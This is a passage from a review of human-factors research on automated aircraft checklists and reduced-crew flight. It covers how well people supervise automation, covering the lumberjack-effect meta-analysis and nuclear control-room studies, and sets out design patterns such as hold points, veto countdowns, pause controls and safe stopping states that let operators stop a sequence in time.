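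He left the thrust, flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and trim to the pilot, even though a machine could operate them. A pilot who suddenly has to take over from the autopilot needs to know the aircraft's basic configuration, and is more likely to know it after setting it by hand. This reason differs from the one for leaving out irreversible switches, since a pilot can usually reverse a flap setting.

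The 39% is a share of items, not time. Reitsma points out that a long operational note takes much longer to read than a short instruction, and a pilot follows only some of the branches in a checklist. Even so, his dissertation concludes that the estimate "appears to be a reliable predictor" of the time saved, because the experiment produced similar percentages.

The match is probably partly a coincidence. Reitsma's count, based on the 737's handbook, includes 175 decision items, such as checking whether a light has gone out. The experiment compared the new design with the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, which already handles such decisions. Without them, 461 items remain, or 28% of the total. The prototype also did several things besides carrying out items, and two failures are too few to test a prediction about 159 checklists.

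### Flying with fewer pilots

Much of the interest in automated checklists comes from reduced-crew operations, in which airliners would fly with fewer pilots than they do now. Proposals range from leaving one pilot in the cockpit during part of a long flight, so that the airline needs no relief crew, to having only one pilot on board. Supporters expect lower operating costs, some relief from pilot shortages and more room for passengers or cargo. A single pilot can already fly most airliners in an emergency, so the aircraft is not the main obstacle.

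A second pilot catches errors, shares the work at busy times and takes over if the first becomes ill. Reitsma reviews simulator studies in which pilots working alone took longer to deal with malfunctions, made less well-informed decisions and flew less safely. Even a large crew can have too much to do. After an engine on an Airbus A380 broke apart and damaged many other systems, a crew of five needed more than 90 minutes to work through the problems and land.

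Reitsma proposes that the machine manage the aircraft's systems while the pilot plans the flight. He expected that pilots who no longer configure the systems would probably know less about their condition, so he also designed displays that show how a failure or a storm affects the route, for example by colouring the affected airports and airspace. The displays gather and analyse information, but the pilot still makes the decisions.

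In a test with four scenarios, 32 airline pilots made better-informed decisions and were more involved in replanning with the new displays than with current ones, although they did not necessarily decide faster. With the current displays, they had trouble translating weather warnings written as coordinates into places on a map, so they overlooked some of their options. The new displays drew the hazardous areas on the map.

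Some pilots avoided coloured areas or airports without fully understanding why they should. Reitsma describes this as a sign of over-reliance and confirmation bias. He recommends that the information be highly reliable and that airlines train pilots to question it, but he warns that the extra checking could cancel out the time saved by the automated checklist. The pilots in this test could ignore the display at any time, much as an operator can press a stop button, but a pilot who doesn't know why an airport is coloured is unlikely to notice when the colour is wrong.

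The checklist experiment can't establish that one pilot would be enough. Its participants had no flying to do, and the checklist design relies on a second person for the most dangerous switches. A pilot flying alone has nobody to confirm that the pilot or the machine is about to shut down the correct engine. A participant in the study by Saunders and colleagues raised this worry about the two most critical switches. According to the same paper, the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, holds that intelligent assistants should collaborate with pilots and not replace them. Reitsma similarly concludes that such tools may help both two-pilot crews and pilots flying alone, but can never fully replace a highly experienced colleague.

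## Do people notice when automation they supervise goes wrong?

The automated checklist in the Delft experiment made no mistakes, so the experiment could not test whether pilots would notice one. Other researchers have tested supervision by letting automation work properly for a while and then making it fail, or by asking people where their attention was while they watched it. Their results give good reason to doubt that people supervise machines well, but differ on how much of the problem comes from the level of automation.

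### What automation leaves for people to do

Much of this research starts from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, where operators in a control room look after a continuous industrial process. She observed that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Operators are then expected to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

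People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

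The operator also has to know what the automation should be doing. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check them as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. It is easier for a pilot watching ten switches, because the checklist gives the right order in advance. A pilot who knows the checklist could in principle spot a wrong switch, although half a second is very little time to do so.

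Operators find it hard to take over from automation because they lack practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner when something has gone wrong and they have to take over.

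Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in within seconds must act on much less information.

A stop button avoids part of this problem because pressing it takes no skill. But the pilot must then deal with a half-finished sequence, and the difficulties Bainbridge describes begin at that point.

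Automation can also hide the fault the operator is supposed to notice. A control system that compensates for a slowly growing fault keeps the readings normal until it can't compensate any longer, so even an attentive operator would see nothing wrong until late.

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and industrial practice, and did not report an experiment of her own. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

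### Why attention drifts

Reliable automation also changes how closely people watch it. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, attribute complacency to a blind reliance that leads operators to overestimate a system's competence. They cite Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) for the idea.

Trust partly explains why people miss faults in automation they supervise. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, review studies in which people tended to rely on automation they trusted and to reject automation they did not. Trust grows while a system performs well, but it lags behind changes in performance and sometimes depends on irrelevant features such as the screen's colours and layout. A pilot who has watched 200 correct sequences will probably trust the next one just as much, even if a software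 update has introduced a fault.

However, relying on automation doesn't prove that people trust it. According to slides published by the National Academies, people will use automation they distrust if they are busy enough or if their employer requires it. Looking away can also be sensible. If a checklist goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, a pilot who watches every switch spends 999 runs watching a checklist that works instead of something else, such as the weather radar. Complacency in the harmful sense means checking less than the risk justifies, which is hard to establish without knowing how often the automation fails and what else needed attention.

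Gouraud and colleagues tried to measure drifting attention directly. Six men at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, looked after a simulated uncrewed aircraft in two 45-minute sessions. They steered it around obstacles themselves in one session, and in the other an automatic system steered while they pressed a button to acknowledge each change of course. A questionnaire on where their attention had been appeared about every two minutes.

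During the first half of the session, the median rate of mind wandering was 40% with and without automation. During the second half, it stayed at 40% under manual control but rose to 80% with automation. The difference appeared after roughly the half hour that Bainbridge mentions. Participants' minds wandered even though they acknowledged every manoeuvre, much as a plant operator can write down readings without paying attention to them.

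The result is weaker than its reported p-value of 0.002 suggests. With six people and one value per person, a test of this kind can't give a p-value below about 0.03, so the calculation must have treated several values from each person as separate observations. Gouraud and colleagues also did not report whether the participants caught the single error the automation made during the session, and a person whose mind wanders might still notice an aircraft heading for an obstacle.

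A cockpit study by Casner and Schooler found no significant link between the level of automation and mind wandering, but pilots' minds wandered more when the pilots were not interacting with their surroundings. This suggests that having nothing to do may matter more than the level of automation.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared consent with full automation more directly. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while monitoring a panel of lights and gauges and dealing with targets on the ground. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target, but the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they controlled the release, even though they had one more thing to do.

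Hancock had expected pilots to find it stressful to be responsible for an action they could not directly control. A simpler explanation is that he had told them they would have to report how many targets the system destroyed correctly in the fully automatic trial, and keeping count may have slowed them down. Even so, the experiment suggests that a pilot who must check an automatic action is still occupied by it and may attend less well to everything else.

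### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. An operator can lose it without feeling inattentive. Lee and Seppelt describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew followed a convincing electronic chart for more than 24 hours after it lost its satellite signal, until the ship ran aground.

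Researchers have looked for a level of automation that would give most of the benefit without this loss. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris reported that participants at medium levels stayed more aware and recovered better when they had to return to manual control. This result is one origin of the belief that operators should stay partly involved.

Four years later, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reported a more complicated result. Thirty people performed a control task that consisted of monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The computer did different parts of the task in different conditions, and the automation failed several times.

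Participants benefited most from automation that carried out the chosen action, but only while it worked. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice of option reduced workload and raised awareness but improved performance only slightly. Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which suggests that sharing a function does not always keep people usefully engaged.

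This counts against D4 and D6, because both automate carrying out the action. But the task was a laboratory exercise, and participants lacked the years of experience with it that a pilot has with a checklist.

### What 18 experiments show together

Single experiments like these are usually small, and they contradict one another. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 of them. Its main finding was that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This became known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

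Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used an unusual method to pool the results. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. A condition ranked higher if it automated a function more fully, automated more functions, or automated a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to implementing actions. The team then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, and gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly.

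Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is +1 if performance rises with every step in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. If an experiment has three conditions and performance is better only in the most automated one, tau is 0.82. The table shows how many experiments went in each direction and the average tau.

| Measure | Experiments | Rose with automation | No clear change | Fell with automation | Average tau |
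|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by the operators | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal running is clear, but the losses in recovery and awareness are less certain. Their p-values were about 0.03 and 0.05 in one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would double them. The method also discards information. It counts an experiment too small to detect anything as zero, even if the results leaned one way, and a slight but significant effect can produce the same tau as a very large one.

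Despite the trade-off, more automation can still be better. If automation fails once in 1,000 runs, it is worth having when its benefit in an ordinary run is more than about a thousandth of the extra damage it causes in a failed one. If automating a checklist saves two minutes, for example, it is worth doing unless a failure does extra damage equivalent to losing more than about 33 hours. In an emergency, the damage might well be greater than that.

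The sharpest losses appeared when automation went from only gathering and analysing information to also selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared these two levels, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action helps a person remember and understand the situation, so someone who no longer makes the choice is less ready to take over.

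The figure of −0.90 is less certain than it looks because, judging by the published table of results, only two of the six experiments measured recovery by hand, and both were by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in Berlin. In their 2012 experiment, participants had to keep a changing process on target. Higher degrees of automation improved their normal performance and lowered their workload, but reduced their awareness and worsened their recovery. In the 2011 experiment, recovery worsened without a measurable change in awareness, so loss of awareness can't be the whole explanation.

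### What this implies for a sequence that starts itself

A system that starts a sequence by itself has usually also chosen that sequence, so D6 comes after the step where the losses seemed greatest.

D4 is harder to classify. A pilot who diagnoses the leak and picks the checklist has made the decision, but Reitsma graded decision selection in current cockpits as already highly automated. Much of the loss may therefore come before the automation moves any switch.

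If so, automating the switches should do comparatively little further harm, but in the 1999 experiment, people who no longer carried out the actions recovered less well. The meta-analysis also recommended keeping operators involved in both choosing and carrying out actions if recovery after a failure is a serious concern. D2 meets that standard better than D4 or D6 because the pilot still moves every switch.

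In the pooled results, the losses also seemed to grow with each increase in automation, and there was little evidence of a middle level up to which designers could automate without risk.

However, most of this evidence is about a different kind of failure from the one interruption is meant to deal with. In the recovery measure, the automation stopped working altogether and participants had to do the job by hand, without first having to notice a subtle error. At D6, the dangerous case is a sequence that runs smoothly but is wrong, and the progress bar may look normal.

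The awareness measure comes closer to this case. It included both direct tests of what people knew and errors such as following wrong advice without noticing that it was wrong. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments, did not clearly change in four and rose in two. These results give designers reason to be cautious about relying on operators to spot a bad sequence, but they do not show how often operators would miss one.

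### Nuclear crews and the missing trade-off

The strongest challenge comes from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which tested licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator. The crews carried out procedures with a computerised system that either did none of the work or provided one of three degrees of support, so the experiment resembles an automated checklist more closely than most of the laboratory studies do.

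The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They did not cope measurably worse with failures, and their workload did not change as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned the evidence behind the meta-analysis, noting that only four of its 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. One of those four tested airline pilots and found that more automation improved normal performance. The other three found no clear effect on awareness, and one of them found that normal performance got worse.

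Those three results are weak evidence that experts are immune. One experiment had six participants and another had three in each condition. The third tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the tool when it worked. They did slightly, but not significantly, worse with an unreliable tool than with none, which is the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

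Wickens and colleagues replied to the nuclear study with five objections. The failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close, while the procedure system kept working. A working system that helps crews manage faults might reasonably be expected to improve their response. The study also had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance after a failure. It had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that higher degrees of automation left them more out of the loop.

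The most damaging objection is that the study's awareness questionnaire asked crews how important various plant readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the answers may reflect general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of the fault.

The crews also went through four scenarios, each with a stuck valve, so they probably expected a fault after the first. They had no other tasks to attend to. Both conditions make a problem easier to notice than it would be on an ordinary shift.

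The objection about the valve is less persuasive. A stuck valve and a wrong command from the computer can both leave the plant in a different state from the one the automated procedure assumes, and someone has to notice in either case. But the crews never had to catch the procedure system doing something wrong, so the study can't show that they would.

Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The debate then turned to what counts as a failure, and *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to argue that some researchers define it too narrowly. This matters for interruption because automation often does what its designers intended when that is the wrong thing to do. The computer that deletes altitude limits after a runway change, for example, is working as designed.

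Laboratory failures are also unrealistic because they usually occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. Experienced pilots and controllers often know the conditions in which a system becomes unreliable, and can watch it more closely then. Experiments with random failures may therefore underestimate how well experts notice failures. But participants typically see a failure within an hour or so, while a pilot might go years without one, so these experiments may also overestimate how well people notice failures at work, whether or not they are experts.

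Neither side has shown whether the trade-off holds for professionals. The nuclear study is too small and indirect to rule it out, but the experiments that support it mostly tested people with a few hours of training or less. In their 2020 reply, Wickens and his colleagues fairly described whether the trade-off applies to complex work as an open question. Wickens was still presenting the trade-off to a NASA audience in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021).

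Newer research on cars has not settled the question either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated driving as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and studies disagree about whether automation changes drivers' mental workload.

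### Whether levels are the right thing to study

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning complain that levels of automation have not helped designers predict what people will do. They trace the approach to the early 1950s and argue that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, refining the levels is unlikely to help.

Their practical examples are stronger evidence than the age of the theory. They quote an American aviation report on airlines that had written explicit levels of automation into their policies. Several of these airlines tried the levels and then dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

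Classifying automation by level also focuses attention on who does what, and away from other questions. Jamieson and Skraaning read a 2002 critique by Dekker and Woods as a protest against this narrowing. In their own work on nuclear plants, they had to decide whether a crew should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it. An airline designing an automated checklist faces similar questions that LOAT doesn't cover, such as whether both pilots can see the progress bar and which of them may stop the sequence.

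David Kaber, who had worked on the 1999 experiment, began this exchange with a paper that accepted some of the criticism. He acknowledged that individual experiments give inconsistent results, but wanted finer-grained levels tested in more realistic work. He also thought researchers should hesitate to discard the idea until they had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not much use to a designer, even if there is no alternative.

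*Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) took a position closer to Kaber's, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of the concerns about its use in design. Sheridan had helped invent the levels of automation but was less hopeful about a science of dividing work between people and machines. According to EE World, he expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

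The dispute extends to whether situation awareness is a valid concept. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends it against critics who cite findings that measures of it correlate poorly with performance. If the critics are right, crews who score higher on awareness would not necessarily catch more faults. That would undermine the nuclear study's most striking result and the meta-analysis's evidence on awareness, but not the meta-analysis's evidence on recovery.

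Levels are still a short way to record whether a system waits for the pilot to start a sequence. They are much less useful for predicting whether the pilot will notice a mistake, because that also depends on what the display shows.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still contributes to an accident. In its aviation examples, crews did not get the information they needed about their automatic flight systems. Such a crew can be fully attentive and still see no reason to interrupt the automation.

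## What must a design provide so that a person can stop in time?

An operator can see a mistake and still press the stop button too late. They can stop the sequence in time only if the mistake becomes visible early enough for them to react and for the machine to halt before the mistake does harm.

### The timing condition

Take the moment when something first looks wrong, on the display or on the equipment itself. The operator has to notice it, understand it, decide to stop the sequence and press the control. The machine then has to halt. The stop comes in time only if

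time until the harmful step > time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the machine to halt.

If nothing looks wrong until the harmful switch moves, no operator has time to stop it, and the design needs an earlier sign of trouble or a different sequence.

Nuclear engineers make a similar comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Human Factors Issues* (2008) covers the case in which a software fault disables a reactor's digital protection system and operators must act by hand. The plant's owner must show that operators have more time than they need to diagnose the problem and act. The owner adds a margin, which can equal the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single credible mistake. Crews then perform the actions in a full simulator, and every crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Otherwise,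 the plant needs backup automation.

The NRC wrote these rules for manual backup actions, where operators may have many minutes to spare, but testing every crew is a good idea for a stop button too. If the average operator needs five seconds and the design allows exactly five, roughly half of the stops will come too late. The margin also matters because people sometimes reach for the wrong control.

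### A worked example

The Delft checklist moves one switch every half second and leaves the irreversible generator disconnect switch to the pilot. Suppose a less cautious designer automates that switch too, as the 12th of 20 in the sequence. One generator fails, and the system starts the checklist for the healthy one. The first three switches are the same in both checklists, so the error first becomes visible at the fourth.

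The operator needs five seconds to stop the sequence: two to notice the fourth switch, one and a half to understand it, half a second to decide and one to press the button. The machine halts at once, but by then ten more switches, numbers 5 to 14, have moved and the healthy generator has been off for a second.

The table compares this design with three alternatives. Apart from the half second per switch, the numbers are invented for illustration.

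| Design | Switches moved after the first sign | Is the generator lost? | Extra time in every correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second per switch | 10 | Yes | None |
| The same, with a hold point before switch 12 | 7 | No | However long the operator takes to answer |
| 0.875 seconds per switch | 5 | No | 7.5 seconds |
| A list that the operator reads before the start | None, if the operator spots the error | No, if the operator spots the error | About 20 seconds, at one second per line |

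The hold point removes the deadline for the most important step. The machine stops after switch 11 and waits, so an operator who needs five minutes can still save the generator. The hold point doesn't help with the seven switches that have already moved, and it fails if the operator approves switch 12 out of habit.

Slowing the sequence down is an easy remedy here. At 0.875 seconds per switch, the operator has seven seconds before switch 12 moves, which leaves a two-second margin. Linskens and colleagues chose half a second to ensure that each switch had reached its position and the flight deck had registered the new configuration. A designer who started from the pilot's reaction time, rather than these equipment requirements, might well choose a slower pace.

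Designers can also look for timing problems before they build anything. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) had a computer simulation of human thinking drive a simulated car, then reduced the simulated driver's behaviour to a simple model. An algorithm searched for a strategy that would keep the automation safe whatever the modelled driver did. If it finds none, the designer can model the driver in more detail or change what the automation may do. A strategy it does find is guaranteed safe only for people who behave like the model, and distracted people may not, so the method is more useful for showing that a design leaves too little time than for proving that it leaves enough.

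### Showing the whole sequence in advance

A preview lets the operator reject a wrong sequence before any switch has moved. It takes time to read, and it can't show a fault that arises during the run, such as a switch that sticks.

Nuclear control rooms have long experience with this trade-off because they are moving from paper procedures to computerised ones. Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring (2011), in *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, summarise how an engineering standard, IEEE 1786, divides the computerised kind:

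- Type 1 displays the procedure on a screen and links its parts.
- Type 2 also shows live plant data in the steps and evaluates their logic, for example whether a pressure is above its limit.
- Type 3 can also send commands to equipment and, when the operator says so, evaluate a predefined sequence of steps.

Only type 3 resembles the checklists that run automatically. Gertman and colleagues point out that operators with a paper procedure page forward to see the coming steps, and that a computerised procedure may not allow this. The problem is worse when the sequence branches. A procedure with three independent yes-or-no conditions can take eight routes, so a preview must either show all eight or show one that may be wrong. They recommend that the system clearly indicate which branch it has selected, so that operators can still look ahead.

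They based their recommendations on published research and talks with experts, and did not test them on operators. The older guidance on computerised procedures, which O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2000) documented for the NRC in *Computer-Based Procedure Systems*, has a firmer basis. According to Gertman and colleagues, it draws on experiments, operating experience and the consensus of industry representatives.

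### Showing the current and next step

Showing the current and next steps shortens the time a person needs to notice and understand an error. In the worked example, a line naming switch 4 and its generator might save the operator more than a second. The Delft progress bar did not name the steps, and the pilots asked for more feedback.

The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, published in 2020, recommend that when automation works with the operator's consent, the display list everything the automation has done and has yet to do. The display should also show the automation's current goal and let operators see its status at a glance.

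The display should show the state of the equipment as well as what the automation is doing. NRC illustrates the hidden faults that Bainbridge described with a system that masks a leak in a tank by pumping in more water to keep the level right. A checklist display can also mislead if it reports only that the computer has sent a command, when the pilot needs to know whether the valve has closed.

All this information takes up space and attention. Pilots in Olson's research missed errors on a page cluttered with similar numbers, and a display that lists 20 steps, their goals and their results could cause the same trouble. NRC addresses this by putting the overall status on the top display and the details on lower ones. That keeps the screen readable, but an operator who has to open a second page to understand the problem loses a few seconds.

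NRC also suggests a colour code for how well the automation is likely to perform: green when conditions match those it was designed for, yellow when they start to differ and red when the operator can no longer rely on it. This could help operators decide when to watch closely. However, the system can only turn yellow for conditions its designers thought of, so it can stay green when an error they did not foresee occurs.

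### Hold points

At a hold point, the operator has as long as the situation allows to look at the results and decide about the next step. NRC's 2008 guidance recommends one wherever:

- the next step carries a caution or warning;
- the operator has to decide something or enter data;
- the computer lacks information that a person can check;
- a colleague should check the step;
- the step could breach the plant's operating limits, or carries a risk that the operator's involvement would significantly reduce.

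In some new reactors, the automation completes one part of the startup and stops, and the operator checks the result before authorising the next part. The NRC describes an alternative in which the automation checks each result itself and stops only if it meets something unexpected. This saves time, but it depends on the automation recognising what is unexpected.

The operator's options at a hold point also matter. In its 2020 guidelines, the NRC mentions continuing, returning to an earlier task and skipping one, and wants the display to explain the consequences of each. An operator who can skip a task can modify the sequence, which corresponds to D3 rather than D4 in the European taxonomy.

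Each added hold point slows the sequence. If a 20-switch sequence that normally takes ten seconds pauses after every fifth switch, and the operator takes four seconds each time, the three pauses add 12 seconds. With a hold point before every switch, the design becomes step-by-step approval, and operators will probably approve most steps without much thought. Hold points also have to come where the equipment can wait. A pause between closing one valve and opening another may leave a pump pushing against a closed pipe.

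The 2008 guidance would not allow D6 for these procedures. It lets the computer recommend a procedure but requires the operator to select and start it. It also requires that the operator can easily interrupt an automated sequence and then go through the procedure one step at a time. This second requirement is useful for any stop function, because a pilot who interrupts a checklist with only some switches set still needs guidance to finish the remaining steps.

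### A timed veto window

A countdown before the first action lets the operator object without requiring an answer. If the operator objects in time, the sequence never starts, so there is nothing to repair, as there would be after a late stop. A countdown suits an operator who may be too busy to approve a sequence that should usually go ahead.

The window must also meet the timing condition. In the example above, the operator needs five seconds to react to a sign of trouble, so a five-second countdown would leave no margin. The pilots in the A330 trial by Saunders and colleagues found countdowns of about this length too short, but one warned that a long countdown would take up the pilot's attention.

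For irreversible steps, a hold point is safer than a countdown, because a distracted operator lets the countdown run out. A countdown may be safer when delay is the greater danger. If fluid is draining at ten gallons a minute, five gallons are lost during a 30-second countdown, but the whole tank drains if nobody answers a hold point.

The NRC also recommends that automation warn operators before it changes its own mode or takes over more of the work, early enough for them to block the change. The system should then confirm the change afterwards, so that an operator who missed the warning at least learns that the change has happened.

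### Pausing and aborting

A pause halts the sequence so that it can resume where it stopped, while an abort ends it. An operator who is merely unsure wants a pause. If the only control is an abort, that operator has to choose between losing the whole sequence and letting it run.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stop buttons because stopping is costly and restarting is slow. They prefer to let a process run or find an unofficial workaround. If so, making it easy to pause and resume also makes people decide faster, because a mistaken pause does less harm.

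A design can make stopping too easy. Gertman and colleagues want the system to ask for confirmation when an operator interrupts an automatic sequence, in case the interruption was an accident. That prevents some needless stops, but if the operator takes one second to answer and the sequence keeps running, two more switches move. A better design pauses the sequence at the first press and then asks whether to abort or resume. A deliberate press then takes effect at once, and an accidental one delays the sequence by a second or two.

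The same researchers want the system to show what will happen if the operator overrides a sequence. This information is also easier to use during a pause, when they can read it without a deadline.

Resuming has its own risk, because conditions can change while the sequence is paused. A checklist that was right when the pilot paused it might be wrong two minutes later if a second pump has failed. The system should recheck the starting conditions before resuming, or at least tell the operator how long the sequence has been paused.

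### A stop that stays in force

An interrupted sequence should remain stopped until someone deliberately restarts it. Otherwise the operator has to keep stopping it, as happened to pilots whose aircraft repeated an automatic action after they had countered it. The drawback is that an operator may forget to restart something useful.

In a control room, another person may also undo the stop. Gertman and colleagues recommend locking an on-screen control while one operator is using it, so that a colleague cannot reverse the action by mistake. But a lock can also shut out the person who needs to act. Gertman and colleagues describe a system that gives control to one operator, identified by a personal code or biometric data. A procedure during a plant shutdown can take 14 to 18 hours, which is longer than a shift, and if the first operator goes home without transferring control, the next one may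 be unable to intervene.

The stop also has to work when the software fails. A computerised procedure, unlike a paper one, can freeze in the middle of a step. If the stop button is on the same screen, the operator loses that too, so the button needs its own path to the equipment. To guard against losing the procedure itself, the NRC requires a backup for emergency procedures, either on paper or on a separate safety-grade computer. The backup must have the same content, and operators must be able to switch to it quickly.

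### A safe state, and why cutting the power can be wrong

A designer has to know whether the equipment can safely stay in the condition it is in when someone presses stop. A sequence of 20 switches can stop partway at 19 points, or more if it branches, and some of those points may be dangerous.

One remedy is to let the machine continue to the next safe stopping point. This adds to the right side of the timing condition. If the next safe point is three switches away, the machine takes another 1.5 seconds to halt, and the operator has to react that much sooner. The display should show that the system has received the command and is still moving, or the operator may think the button has failed and press it again.

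Switching off the power removes the energy driving a machine's motors, but it does not always stop the machine quickly or safely. If a robot arm is holding an engine block with an electromagnet, the block falls when the power goes off. A heavy saw blade that its motor could have braked in two seconds may keep turning for much longer without power. A cooling pump stops even if the equipment it cools is still hot.

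The saw needs a controlled stop, in which the motor brakes the blade before the power goes off. The robot arm needs power even after it has stopped moving, or at least until it has put the block down. But leaving the power on is also dangerous, because a fault could make the arm move again while somebody is standing next to it. Cutting the power immediately is right when the motors are causing the harm and nothing depends on them to stay cool, upright or closed. No single kind of stop is best for every machine, or even for one machine at every point in its work.

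### Reversing completed steps

An undo function lets the operator correct an error even after the sequence has ended. It is most useful when the result is easier to judge than the action, for instance when a pilot can't tell why a switch is moving but sees at once that the wrong light has come on. The NRC recommends that computerised procedures give operators a simple way to recover from a wrong action.

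People seem to like being able to undo what an automated system does. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a home system that recognises medicines and records when a person takes them. One asked for confirmation before recording, one recorded automatically and offered an undo button, and one was fully automatic, with no routine way to undo. The study had 53 participants and included interviews with 11 older adults. Participants preferred automation that saved routine effort but still let them correct it. They rated the fully automatic version lower for trust, autonomy and satisfaction, although it interrupted them less.

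These are opinions about the system, and You and Zhou did not test whether participants caught its errors. The example also shows the limits of an undo button, which can delete the record of a pill but can't undo swallowing it.

A machine can reverse its own movements more easily than their effects. Closing a valve, for example, doesn't recover the fluid that escaped while it was open. Reversing the steps can also cause new harm. If the system safely switched on a pump and then opened a valve, running those steps backwards would close the valve while the pump was still running. Designers therefore can't assume that a reversed sequence is safe and have to test it separately.

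### Leaving irreversible steps out

If the pilot carries out the irreversible steps, as in the Delft design, the automation cannot complete one before the pilot stops it. But this gives the pilot more work, perhaps at the busiest moment of the flight, and people also carry out irreversible steps by mistake.

It isn't always obvious which steps to leave out. You and Zhou sort medication tasks by how routine they are and how serious an error would be. They would automate frequent, serious tasks if people can undo or review them immediately, and require explicit confirmation for rare, serious ones. This is sensible as long as the undo works. A frequent action that nobody can reverse should also require explicit confirmation, because being routine doesn't make its damage any easier to repair.

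The decision can also concern a whole procedure. *Nuclear power plants* (2016), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives guidance on which types of procedure to computerise and how far to computerise them.

### Intervening for a limited time

In most of these patterns, an interruption ends automatic operation until somebody restarts it. Herrmann's idea of "intervenability" covers a wider range of actions. In his account, an intervention temporarily changes how an automated process behaves, and the automation then resumes its normal work.

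He illustrates this with a car that parks itself. Suppose the driver sees a group of small children approaching:

- The driver can switch the parking off until the children have passed. This takes the least mental effort, because the driver only has to decide when to resume.
- If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take over and park by hand, steering and braking in detail.
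- The driver can instead change a setting for this one manoeuvre, for example to make the car change direction farther from the tree, and leave the parking to the machine.

Herrmann ranks these options by how much planning they require, and adds three more demanding ones: changing a setting to see what happens, changing it for a future period, and intervening in several processes that affect each other. The ranking matters for the timing condition because options that require more planning take longer. Switching something off takes one decision, while choosing a new distance from a tree means predicting how the car will respond. A driver has time for that in a slow parking manoeuvre, but when a switch moves every half second, a pilot has time only if the sequence pauses first.

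An intervention that ends by itself keeps people from leaving a system off by mistake. Some truck drivers turn off their automatic braking near motorway entrances because cars cutting in front of them trigger it unnecessarily. They sometimes forget to turn it back on and then drive without its protection. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the braking for a set time and signals when it is active again.

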